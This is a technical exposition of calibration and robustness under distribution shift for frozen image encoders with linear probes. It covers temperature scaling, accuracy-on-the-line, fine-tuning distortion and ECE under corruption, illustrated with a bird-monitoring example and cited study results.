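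They also show that the best temperature is easy to find. The NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, and it has exactly one minimum as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on the validation set. If it makes none, which can happen by chance on a small set, the NLL keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fitted classifier becomes completely certain of every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro's simplest safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence.

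Fitting $T$ to the 100 pigeon-and-crow predictions as a validation set gives $T \approx 1.44$. The three confidences become 0.535, 0.682 and 0.886, and the NLL falls from 0.523 to 0.503, close to the 0.501 that would result from setting each row's confidence equal to its accuracy. The ECE on these same predictions drops from 0.06 to 0.021. It doesn't reach zero because the same $T$ applies to all three rows. The model was already underconfident on the pictures at 0.55, and the $T$ that reduces confidence in the overconfident rows reduces it for these pictures too. The signed gap is now −0.015, a slight underconfidence overall.

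Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative method, which chooses the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy. Here that temperature is $T \approx 1.30$. The signed gap is then zero by construction, but the ECE is 0.025, a little higher than before.

Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error on real data even though it fits only one number. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise 200 species of birds and fitted the temperature on 2,897 validation images, which reduced the ECE from 9.19% to 1.85%. A more flexible method, matrix scaling, multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class. With 200 classes, it has 40,200 numbers to fit, and it raised the ECE on the same dataset to 21.13%. Temperature scaling did not help on a set of Reuters news articles, where calibration was already good and the ECE went from 0.85% to 0.91%.

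Temperature scaling is also useful for comparing encoders because it doesn't change accuracy. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), it removes differences in general over- or underconfidence that can otherwise hide trends between models. It can't improve selective prediction, at least with two classes, because it changes the confidences but not their order. A classifier that answers only for the half of the pictures it is most confident about will answer for the same half as before and make the same mistakes. Guo and colleagues also assume that the validation and test data come from one distribution, so a temperature fitted on clear daylight pictures of birds may not suit pictures taken through a wet lens.

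## Choosing and adapting an encoder to keep accuracy under shift

The bird group's probe does well on clear daylight pictures. In November the same species will visit the feeders, but many pictures will be taken through wet lenses or in poor light. The group can limit the loss of accuracy by choosing a different encoder, or by deciding whether to update the encoder's weights when it trains the classifier. It needs a separate test to find out whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

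### Accuracy on a line

The group could choose an encoder without labelling any blurred pictures if classifiers ranked the same on blurred pictures as on clear ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that rankings often do carry over to shifted data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested them on data like their training data and on shifted data with the same classes. On many of the shifts, a plot of shifted accuracy against ID accuracy was almost a straight line. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 is perfect) for 219 models on ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the same line.

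The lines are straightest when both axes show $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu / \sigma\|\theta\|)$. The shift multiplies the spread by $\gamma$ and moves the centre to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these values gives

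$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term almost vanishes and leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

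With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that is right 60% of the time on familiar data loses about 3 points of accuracy under shift, one at 95% loses about 7.5, and one at 99% loses about 4, although all three lie on the same line. A small drop may therefore mean only that a classifier had little accuracy to lose. Many researchers instead measure effective robustness, which is how far a model lies above the line that other models follow.

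*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports the same pattern. Larger networks lost less accuracy under shift, but their higher ID accuracy explained the advantage. Within one family of networks, size had a correlation of −0.36 with shifted accuracy after controlling for ID accuracy.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found shifts under which ID and OOD accuracy had no clear linear relationship. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50% (chance for two classes) and 95%. On small images with added Gaussian noise, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, which agrees with the theory, since such noise spreads the data out without changing the shape of its distribution.

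The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) also reports a negative correlation, among models that differed only in random seed and length of training. In such cases, choosing the model with the best ID accuracy means choosing one that does worse than others on shifted data.

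The line is also useless when all the candidates have about the same ID accuracy. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares encoders for blood-cell images whose ID accuracies all lie between 0.98 and 0.997. That range is too narrow to fit a meaningful line, and the paper recommends comparing the rankings on each scanner directly. The bird group will have the same problem if its best few encoders all reach 97% on clear pictures.

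A broader benchmark may then predict performance under shift better than the task itself does. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests driving and table-top agents built on two pretrained encoders at several levels of fine-tuning. Performance under shift correlated with the encoder's ImageNet accuracy at 0.92 and 0.86, but with the agent's performance in familiar conditions at −0.22 and −0.50. These correlations are suggestive at best because they come from only two pretrained encoders.

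*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) tries to predict robustness from spectral statistics, which summarise a matrix's eigenvalues or singular values. Among 116 large pretrained models, comparing these statistics identified the more robust of two models in 92% of comparisons within groups of similar architecture and training. However, the predictive statistic differs between groups, and a high value indicates fragility in some and robustness in others, so someone with a new kind of encoder would not know which rule to apply.

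### Whether training without labels helps

Theory gives a reason to expect self-supervised encoders to lie above the line. Suppose nearly all the group's robin pictures come from one feeder in front of a red fence. A network trained with labels can identify robins by the fence without learning the bird's shape. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, argue that training without labels works against such shortcuts. The objective of such training is input-driven, meaning it rewards the encoder for keeping information about the whole image, so the representation should include both the fence and the bird.

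They compared a supervised network with three methods that match two views of an image (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four kinds of autoencoder, which compress an image and reconstruct it. They trained every encoder on the reference data alone. In one dataset, each training image paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, either 0 with a car or 1 with an aeroplane. In the shifted test, the pairs were random and the task was to identify the vehicle. In another dataset, colour matched shape perfectly in training but not in the test. The other two datasets were tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different regions and years.

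A probe can also rely on the fence, even if the representation contains the bird. To separate the two faults, Shi and colleagues froze each encoder and fitted a second probe on a small amount of labelled shifted data. Let $a_{\text{ID}}$ and $a_{\text{shift}}$ be the ordinary probe's accuracies, and $a^*_{\text{shift}}$ the second probe's accuracy on shifted data. Then

$$a_{\text{ID}} - a_{\text{shift}} = \underbrace{(a^*_{\text{shift}} - a_{\text{shift}})}_{\text{linear head bias}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{ID}} - a^*_{\text{shift}})}_{\text{shift sensitivity}}$$

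The linear head bias is the extra accuracy that a better probe gets from the same representations. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on shifted data, first with the ordinary probe and then with the better one.

| Test | Two-view methods | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle beside a digit | 51.3 → 86.1 | 50.6 → 79.9 | 50.7 → 51.5 |
| Shape of a coloured figure | 33.4 → 82.7 | 33.4 → 52.5 | 33.3 → 44.0 |
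| Tumour in tissue | 81.0 → 89.8 | 55.2 → 86.9 | 79.4 → 86.8 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 22.3 → 29.6 | 15.5 → 22.8 | 28.7 → 35.6 |

In the first two rows, every ordinary probe performs at chance. The two-view encoders had learned to distinguish cars from aeroplanes, but their probes used the digit. The supervised encoder had hardly learned the distinction, so a new probe couldn't recover it. Training without labels therefore preserved useful information, but a user would have gained nothing from it without labelled shifted data.

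The two-view methods' advantage is smaller on realistic data. On tissue slides they led by three points, with standard deviations of one or two points. On satellite images the supervised encoder was the most accurate. Shi and colleagues stress that its accuracy fell by 37.7 points under shift, compared with 9.1 for the two-view methods. But its ID accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 38.7% for the two-view methods, so much of their apparent stability comes from starting with lower accuracy. The supervised encoder was still more accurate than they were after the shift.

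Shi and colleagues tested when the order changes by making versions of the tissue and satellite datasets with an adjustable shift. They removed training images so that the place an image came from predicted its label to a chosen degree. At full strength with two hospitals, for example, every healthy sample would come from one and every tumour from the other. On the original satellite data, the supervised encoder led the two-view methods by 6.0 points. It led by 2.3 points when the artificial correlation was at half strength and trailed by 1.2 at full strength. On tissue slides at full strength, the two-view methods averaged 80.9% and the supervised encoder 73.4%, although the supervised result varied by about six points between runs. Input-driven training seems to help most when the training labels correlate with a misleading feature.

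### Pretraining data and newer encoders

These encoders learned only from the reference data, whereas the bird group would download one trained on millions or billions of other images. Such an encoder may have an advantage simply because its pretraining data include wet lenses and odd angles. In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, the last term vanishes only if the classifier is independent of the shift direction $\Delta$, and broad pretraining data can break that independence. In their experiments on wildlife photographs from new camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. On satellite images and re-created versions of CIFAR-10, both kinds of network followed the same line.

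Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, tried to separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. They trained DINO on ten million images and CLIP on the same images with their captions, using the same architecture and training settings. Linear probes on the two encoders reached 66.4% and 65.8% on ImageNet, and 53.5% and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, so accuracy fell by about 13 points with either method. This suggests that data is the main influence on robustness, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but both of their robustness tests were re-creations of existing test sets, with only mild shifts. The method mattered more for telling bird species apart, where CLIP's probe scored 52.3% and DINO's 43.0%.

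Larger self-supervised encoders have since closed most of the gap with those trained on captions. Siméoni and colleagues froze DINOv3 and fitted a probe on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The probe scored 88.4% on held-out ImageNet photographs, only 1.1 points above the older DINOv2. The gains under shift were much larger, from 81.1% to 91.1% on artistic renditions and from 66.4% to 79.0% on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. A linear trend with a slope near one would predict a gain of only about two points on ObjectNet, where the actual gain was about thirteen. PEcore, the strongest caption-trained encoder in the comparison, did slightly better than DINOv3 on both shifted sets (92.2% and 80.2%), but DINOv3 had the lowest error on corrupted images. DINOv3 also scored 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of photographs of plant and animal species, against 87.0%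 for PEcore.

ID accuracy is therefore a weak guide to choosing among large pretrained encoders. Two others in the same comparison, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP, tie at 87.9% on ImageNet but score 74.5% and 81.6% on ImageNet-A, another set of difficult images. It is unclear from this comparison why DINOv3 is more robust than DINOv2, because the two differ in size, data and parts of their training.

Prior exposure to the shifted conditions is one possible cause. The hematology paper tests this by fine-tuning an encoder on labelled blood-cell images from one scanner, then fitting a new probe on the original reference data. ID performance barely changed, but the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on that scanner and from 0.61 to 0.76 on a scanner the encoder had not been trained on. About half the gain on the exposed scanner therefore reflected better features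 for blood cells in general, and the rest was specific to that scanner. If the bird group's winter pictures resemble the web images used for pretraining, the group benefits from this kind of exposure, but its result would be a misleading guide to performance on an unfamiliar infrared camera.

### How fine-tuning can undo robustness

Fine-tuning the chosen encoder usually raises ID accuracy. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with alternatives on ten shifts, using encoders such as MoCo-v2 and CLIP. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

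| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on a frozen encoder | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Their explanation uses a linear model, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, in which the matrix $B$ is the encoder and the vector $v$ is the final layer. Gradient descent changes $B$ only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so $Bu$ does not change if $u$ is perpendicular to all of them. Training also changes $v$, which applies to every input. As $v$ adapts to the altered representations of familiar inputs, it stops fitting the representations of unfamiliar inputs, which have not changed.

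In a small example of this effect, each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right answer is their sum. The pretrained encoder already computes this sum, but $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. A linear probe only has to learn the multiplier $v = 1$ to be right for every input. Fine-tuning usually starts with a random or zero $v$ and also changes the encoder, which becomes $bx_1 + x_2$, with $b = 1$ at the start. Starting from $v = 0$ and taking very small steps, gradient descent keeps $b^2 - v^2$ equal to 1 and stops when $vb = 1$. This gives $b \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$, so the model computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$. It fits the training data exactly but underweights $x_2$ by 21%.

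Starting from the probe's solution avoids this. With $v = 1$ and $b = 1$ the error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In practice the encoder is imperfect and fine-tuning still changes it, but there is less error to correct when the final layer starts out good.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the mean squared error $L_{\text{shift}}$ of the fine-tuned linear model:

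$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ measures how far the final layer starts from the ideal one, $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained encoder, $k$ is the length of the representation, and $w_\star$ is the weight vector of the true rule. The cosine is positive when every direction the encoder uses lies partly outside the training data, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is positive if the shifted inputs vary in every direction. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't remove the problem. It is uninformative when $\epsilon$ is large, because a poor encoder has little worth preserving.

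Several experiments support this account. Even when Kumar and colleagues used shifted test data to choose when to stop fine-tuning, it reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning also moved the representations of familiar animal pictures further than those of shifted ones, by an average of 0.0188 against 0.0167. This difference is much smaller than in the linear model, where the representations of inputs perpendicular to the training data do not move at all, so distortion may be only part of the explanation.

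The average loss also hides large differences between shifts. Fine-tuning trailed the probe by 18 to 24 points on three of the ten, which involved changes of artistic style or deliberately difficult photographs, and these three account for almost all of the average gap. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely matches the original test set, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the probe 82.7%. Fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable choice for the bird group if next year's pictures will look much like this year's, but a riskier one if the cameras will switch to infrared at night. Training the probe first adds little work in either case.

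Another remedy is to train fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a study of locating manipulated regions in images, LoRA had a higher average F1 than full fine-tuning and lost less performance when the images were later processed. The best LoRA setting led by 0.712 to 0.630 with a small DINOv3 encoder, but only by 0.847 to 0.826 with a large one.

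### Satellite images as a counterexample

*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) found that encoders pretrained on satellite images were about as robust to distribution shift as general-purpose image encoders and fully supervised networks. It tested eight satellite encoders on 11 tasks, each of which paired familiar data with data from another source, period, place or sensor. Performance fell by an average of 15–20% on the unfamiliar data, whatever the encoder's architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning strategy.

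The choice of encoder still matters. If every model loses about a fifth of its performance, the one that does best on familiar data will usually also do best on shifted data, which is another version of Miller and colleagues' line. But here too, results vary around the average. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three models came first on one or two of the five types of shift.

The *EarthShift* result conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' on the value of freezing the encoder. One of their ten tests used satellite images, with training on North America and testing on Africa and Europe. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 32.0% with full fine-tuning, but only from 49.1% to 36.6% with a linear probe. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their encoder was poorly suited to these images. *EarthShift* covers many more tasks, so its finding is the better guide to what usually happens with satellite encoders,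 but an average over 11 tasks can't rule out a large effect on one of them.

In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) found on five environmental tasks that pretraining tends to improve robustness when labels are scarce. Small differences between encoders deserve little weight. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) evaluated 100 encoders on satellite tasks and found that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 73% of pairwise comparisons between the ten best classifiers on single datasets.

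### Combining supervised and self-supervised representations

If labels and unlabelled data lead encoders to learn different things, a classifier could use both. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning*, tried this on graphs, in which the inputs are linked nodes such as financial transactions or users of a social network. Their main method, Co-Train, trains a supervised and a self-supervised encoder together and adds up their representations:

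$$z = z_{\text{sup}} + g \odot z_{\text{self}}$$

The gate $g$ is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed separately for each node. The operator $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the gate controls how much of each self-supervised feature reaches the classifier. A second method, Dual-Space Retrieval, keeps the encoders separate. It finds the most similar labelled nodes or class averages in each space and gives more weight to the space with the more confident prediction.

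The clearest evidence comes from detecting illicit transactions in nine later periods. A supervised network averaged an F1 score of about 75%, while a self-supervised encoder called DGI, with a linear classifier, averaged only about 55%. Co-Train with the two objectives reached 78%, so a representation that is much worse on its own can still improve the combined model. With a different supervised architecture, the average rose from about 66% to 79%. Part of that gain may have come from the architecture of the self-supervised branch, which had already reached 75% when trained with labels.

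Some of the retrieval results are weaker evidence for self-supervision. In classifying scientific papers from 2018–2020, retrieval reached 56.7%, against 41.0% for the best earlier method, but it reached only 42.0% without a step that averages each node's representation with those of its neighbours. The two spaces disagreed so often on this dataset that Hao and colleagues gave the self-supervised vote a weight of 0.01, against 1 for the supervised vote, so combining them contributed little to the gain. No combination did well on the most difficult case, the last of the nine periods of transactions, where every method scored between 47% and 51%.

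## Testing calibration under shift

The bird group's probe will make more mistakes when the lenses get wet in November. The group can cope with this if the probe's confidence falls along with its accuracy, because a volunteer can then check the low-confidence pictures. If confidence stays high, wrong labels will enter the winter counts unnoticed. The group can't distinguish these two cases by measuring accuracy alone, so it has to measure calibration again on shifted pictures.

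### Fit on clean data, test on shifted data

The usual test follows Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an early large comparison of confidence estimates under shift. For the bird group it would have four steps:

1. Fit the linear probe on clean labelled pictures.
2. Fit the temperature on a separate set of clean labelled pictures.
3. Freeze both, and compute accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and the signed calibration gap on clean test pictures.
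4. Corrupt the test pictures at several levels of severity and compute the same three numbers at each level. Repeat this on naturally shifted pictures, such as those from a new camera.

Ideally the signed gap stays near zero as accuracy falls. The group has to fit the temperature on clean pictures because it has no labelled winter pictures when it sets up the system. Artificial corruption lets the group control the severity of the shift, but real shifts can behave differently, so it needs to test on both. It should also exclude from the tests any corrupted copies of the pictures it used to fit the temperature.

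Chance inflates the ECE more at some accuracies than at others, so ECE comparisons under shift need care. The signed gap does not have this bias. Take a perfectly calibrated classifier with 100 predictions in each bin. Chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.017 if the classifier is right 95% of the time in every bin, and about 0.040 if it is right 50% of the time. The measured ECE can therefore more than double under shift while the true calibration error stays at zero. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gives an example in which the same set of networks showed a positive or a negative relation between ECE and classification error, depending on the number of bins.

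### What the first comparisons found

Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five severities, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low on clean and mildly distorted images, but the ECE rose considerably as the distortion grew. Ensembles, which average the class probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights, did best under strong shift. The ensembles had ten networks, although five gave most of the benefit. Size alone doesn't explain the advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong shift.

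Experiments comparing ways of estimating confidence found that good calibration on clean data did not guarantee good calibration under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 networks from 16 architecture families, and its results were more encouraging. The families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on clean ImageNet were usually also the best on shifted versions. Vision transformers were among the best, and their calibration worsened more slowly under shift than that of older networks. Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under strong shift.

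More pretraining data and self-supervision did not necessarily improve calibration. After temperature scaling, one ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 on clean images whether its pretraining set had 1.3 million images or 300 million. ResNets pretrained with SimCLR and then fine-tuned were worse calibrated than supervised ResNets of similar accuracy.

Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, tested an older form of self-supervision, in which a network learns the labels and an invented task at the same time. In the jigsaw task, for example, the network works out how the pieces of an image were shuffled. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this task lowered the average ECE from 0.286 to 0.241. Two other tasks also lowered it, but a fourth, predicting the relative position of two patches, raised it to 0.366. On corrupted handwritten digits, all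 four tasks made calibration worse, raising the ECE from 0.176 to between 0.179 and 0.209. Every network was about 99% accurate on the clean digits, with an ECE near 0.01, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Newer networks that are underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that some newer networks are underconfident, whereas all the work above, like Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper, treated overconfidence as the usual fault. The study compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which were underconfident, with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling corrected most of the newer models' underconfidence, cutting ConvNeXt's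 ECE to 0.016. It also cut the Vision Transformer's ECE to 0.021.

They then tested the models on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, made from 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The older models' ECE rose with severity, as earlier work would predict, but the newer models' ECE fell even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, the re-created test set, the newer models' ECE also fell, by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the newer models' ECE stayed roughly stable, while the older models' calibration became much worse.

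Recalibrating on clean images could then make calibration worse. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no recalibration. Three methods more flexible than temperature scaling also worsened EVA's calibration at these severities, and recalibration raised its ECE even on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, recalibration improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

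### How two errors can cancel

A model's ECE can fall under shift even if the model has not recognised the difficult images and lowered its confidence accordingly. Suppose a classifier has a mean confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.86 on clean images, and a mean confidence of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.76 on shifted images. If every bin errs in the same direction, the ECE equals the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so it falls from 0.08 to 0.02 even though confidence dropped by only 0.04 and accuracy by 0.10.

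Accuracy dropped by ten points but confidence by only four, so the classifier became more confident relative to its accuracy, as usually happens under shift. The ECE improved only because the classifier was underconfident before the shift, and the rise in relative confidence cancelled most of that error.

Suppose the group first corrects the calibration error on clean pictures. For simplicity, assume there are two classes and every picture in a set gets the same confidence. Raising their confidence from 0.78 to 0.86 requires a temperature of about 0.70, which also raises the confidence on shifted pictures from 0.74 to 0.82.

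| Pictures | Accuracy | Original confidence | Original signed gap | Recalibrated confidence | Recalibrated signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.78 | −0.08 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Shifted | 0.76 | 0.74 | −0.02 | 0.82 | +0.06 |

Recalibration removes the calibration error on clean data but leaves the predictions on shifted data overconfident, with three times their original calibration error. Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern in EVA.

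The cancellation also has a limit. If the original classifier keeps losing four points of confidence for every ten points of accuracy, its signed gap reaches zero when accuracy is about 0.73. At an accuracy of 0.56, its confidence is 0.66, so it is overconfident by 0.10. As accuracy fell, the ECE would fall and then rise again, while the signed gap would rise steadily. Readers given only the ECE would not see the classifier change from underconfident to overconfident.

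Hekler and colleagues attribute the falling ECE to cancellation, and their reliability diagrams support this. Most of the newer models went from underconfident to roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident, although ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift. Cancellation is only part of the explanation, because the newer models also moved less towards overconfidence than the older ones and still had lower ECE under severe shift after recalibration on clean data. Recalibration removes the initial underconfidence, so the remaining advantage looks like a real gain in robustness.

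### Medical images

The ImageNet results did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer and BEiT on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans, using datasets of 780 to more than 109,000 images. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Recalibration helped about as much on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three tasks. Simple temperature-based methods were the most reliable, whereas more flexible methods had done best on clean ImageNet images.

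They also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, some specific to the field, such as black corners. This time the ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE under shift, and BEiT's rose the least.

Hekler and colleagues suspect that the unusual ImageNet results come from training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images, because the same architectures behaved differently after fine-tuning on skin images. That is plausible, but pretraining on a larger image set can't be enough on its own, since their Vision Transformer also had it and still became more overconfident under shift. Regularisation is another possible cause. Label smoothing, for example, discourages high confidence by lowering the training target for the right class from 1 to something like 0.9. Hekler and colleagues did not test these causes separately.

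### Frozen encoders on satellite images

The bird group's setup, with a linear probe on a frozen encoder, is closer to the one in Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Accuracy*. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 frozen encoders on four classification tasks with satellite and aerial images. Eight encoders had learned from such images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The team added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities, and fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per task. Such tests are rare in this field. None of the 152 papers on satellite encoders that the team checked reported a calibration measure.

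On clean images, the two groups of trained encoders had nearly equal accuracy and calibration. Under shift, both became strongly overconfident, and the satellite encoders were more overconfident than the other group. The table gives average results without recalibration.

| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
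| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

At severity 5 the cloud covers the whole image, so no classifier is likely to be accurate. A classifier could still be calibrated by assigning low confidence to its predictions, but these probes did not do so.

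Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoders would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Between the ECE rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3, τ was 0.07. With 16 encoders there are 120 pairs, so about 64 kept their order and 56 swapped, which is little better than chance. The accuracy rankings agreed more closely, with a τ of 0.39, or about 83 pairs in the same order, but under severe sensor noise accuracy on clean images no longer predicted the ranking either.

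With only 16 encoders, each of these correlations is uncertain, but agreement with the clean ranking declined under all three corruptions. Chance in the clean ranking may explain part of the weak agreement on ECE. The clean ECEs all lie between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, so small sampling errors could reorder many encoders. The differences are larger under shift, and the rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 agreed well (τ = 0.72). Whether or not the clean ranking is mostly noise, it is no use for choosing an encoder for cloudy images. Swin-Tiny, for example, had the worst ECE on clean images and the best at cloud severity 3.

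The amount of labelled data has a similar effect on rankings. The τ between rankings of probes fitted on 1% and on 75% of the training data was 0.75 for accuracy but only 0.28 for ECE. Calibration was also worst with the least data, so a group with few labels shouldn't rely on calibration results from a large training set. In segmentation, the rankings for both prediction quality and calibration no longer held once sensor noise reached severity 3.

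### Temperature scaling, ensembles and a Gaussian process

Temperature scaling on clean images made almost no difference to the average ECE under cloud. At severity 3, the average went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. Some individual encoders changed more, in both directions. For Prithvi, a satellite encoder, temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 0.066 from a very high 0.59. For Swin-Tiny, it lowered the ECE by 0.011 at severity 1 but raised it by 0.069 at severity 3 and 0.083 at severity 5. That would make sense if Swin-Tiny's probe was underconfident on clean images, in which case its good results under cloud are also partly due to cancellation.

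An ensemble of five probes helped some encoders considerably. It cut the ECE of OLMo-Base, another satellite encoder, by 0.182 at cloud severity 5, but the ECE stayed above 0.4. It improved Prithvi's calibration at severity 3 but worsened it at severity 5. This is a weaker kind of ensemble than the one Ovadia and colleagues used, because all five probes share one frozen encoder. If a cloud gives a forest nearly the same representation as a lake, all five are likely to classify it as a lake. The comparison with the single probe is also imperfect, because Lehmann and colleagues trained the ensemble's probes with a different optimiser.

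They also replaced the linear probe with a Gaussian process, which represents a distribution over classifiers instead of a single one. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. But the ECE on clean images tripled, from about 0.036 to 0.108, and the method needed more computation and was harder to fit. Lowering confidence on all images could produce a similar pattern, so the result doesn't show that the Gaussian process identified the cloudy images as unfamiliar.

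### Does the representation move?

To look for the cause of the overconfidence, Lehmann and colleagues measured how far corruption changes the representations. Let each row of the matrix $A$ hold the representation of one clean image, and let the same row of $B$ hold that of its corrupted copy. After subtracting each column's mean from both matrices, centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F}$$

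where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images keep the same arrangement relative to each other, even if the whole arrangement rotates or changes size, and it is close to 0 if the two arrangements have nothing in common.

Average CKA between clean and corrupted images was about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the encoders trained on photographs. The satellite encoders' representations therefore changed less, but the probes on them lost just as much accuracy. These probes' confidence was also almost unrelated to how far an image's representation had moved (a correlation of −0.07, compared with −0.17 for probes on the photograph encoders). About 14% of their predictions were wrong, highly confident and made on an image whose representation had moved further than the median, compared with 6% for probes on the photograph encoders.

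Lehmann and colleagues propose that a probe can't lower its confidence if the representation it receives has hardly changed. Stability is normally desirable, and SimCLR's training rewards it, but it helps only if the representation still carries information about class. Here much of that information had been lost or had moved to where the probe couldn't use it. CKA can miss this because it gives little weight to directions in which the representations vary only slightly, and the probe may depend on those directions.

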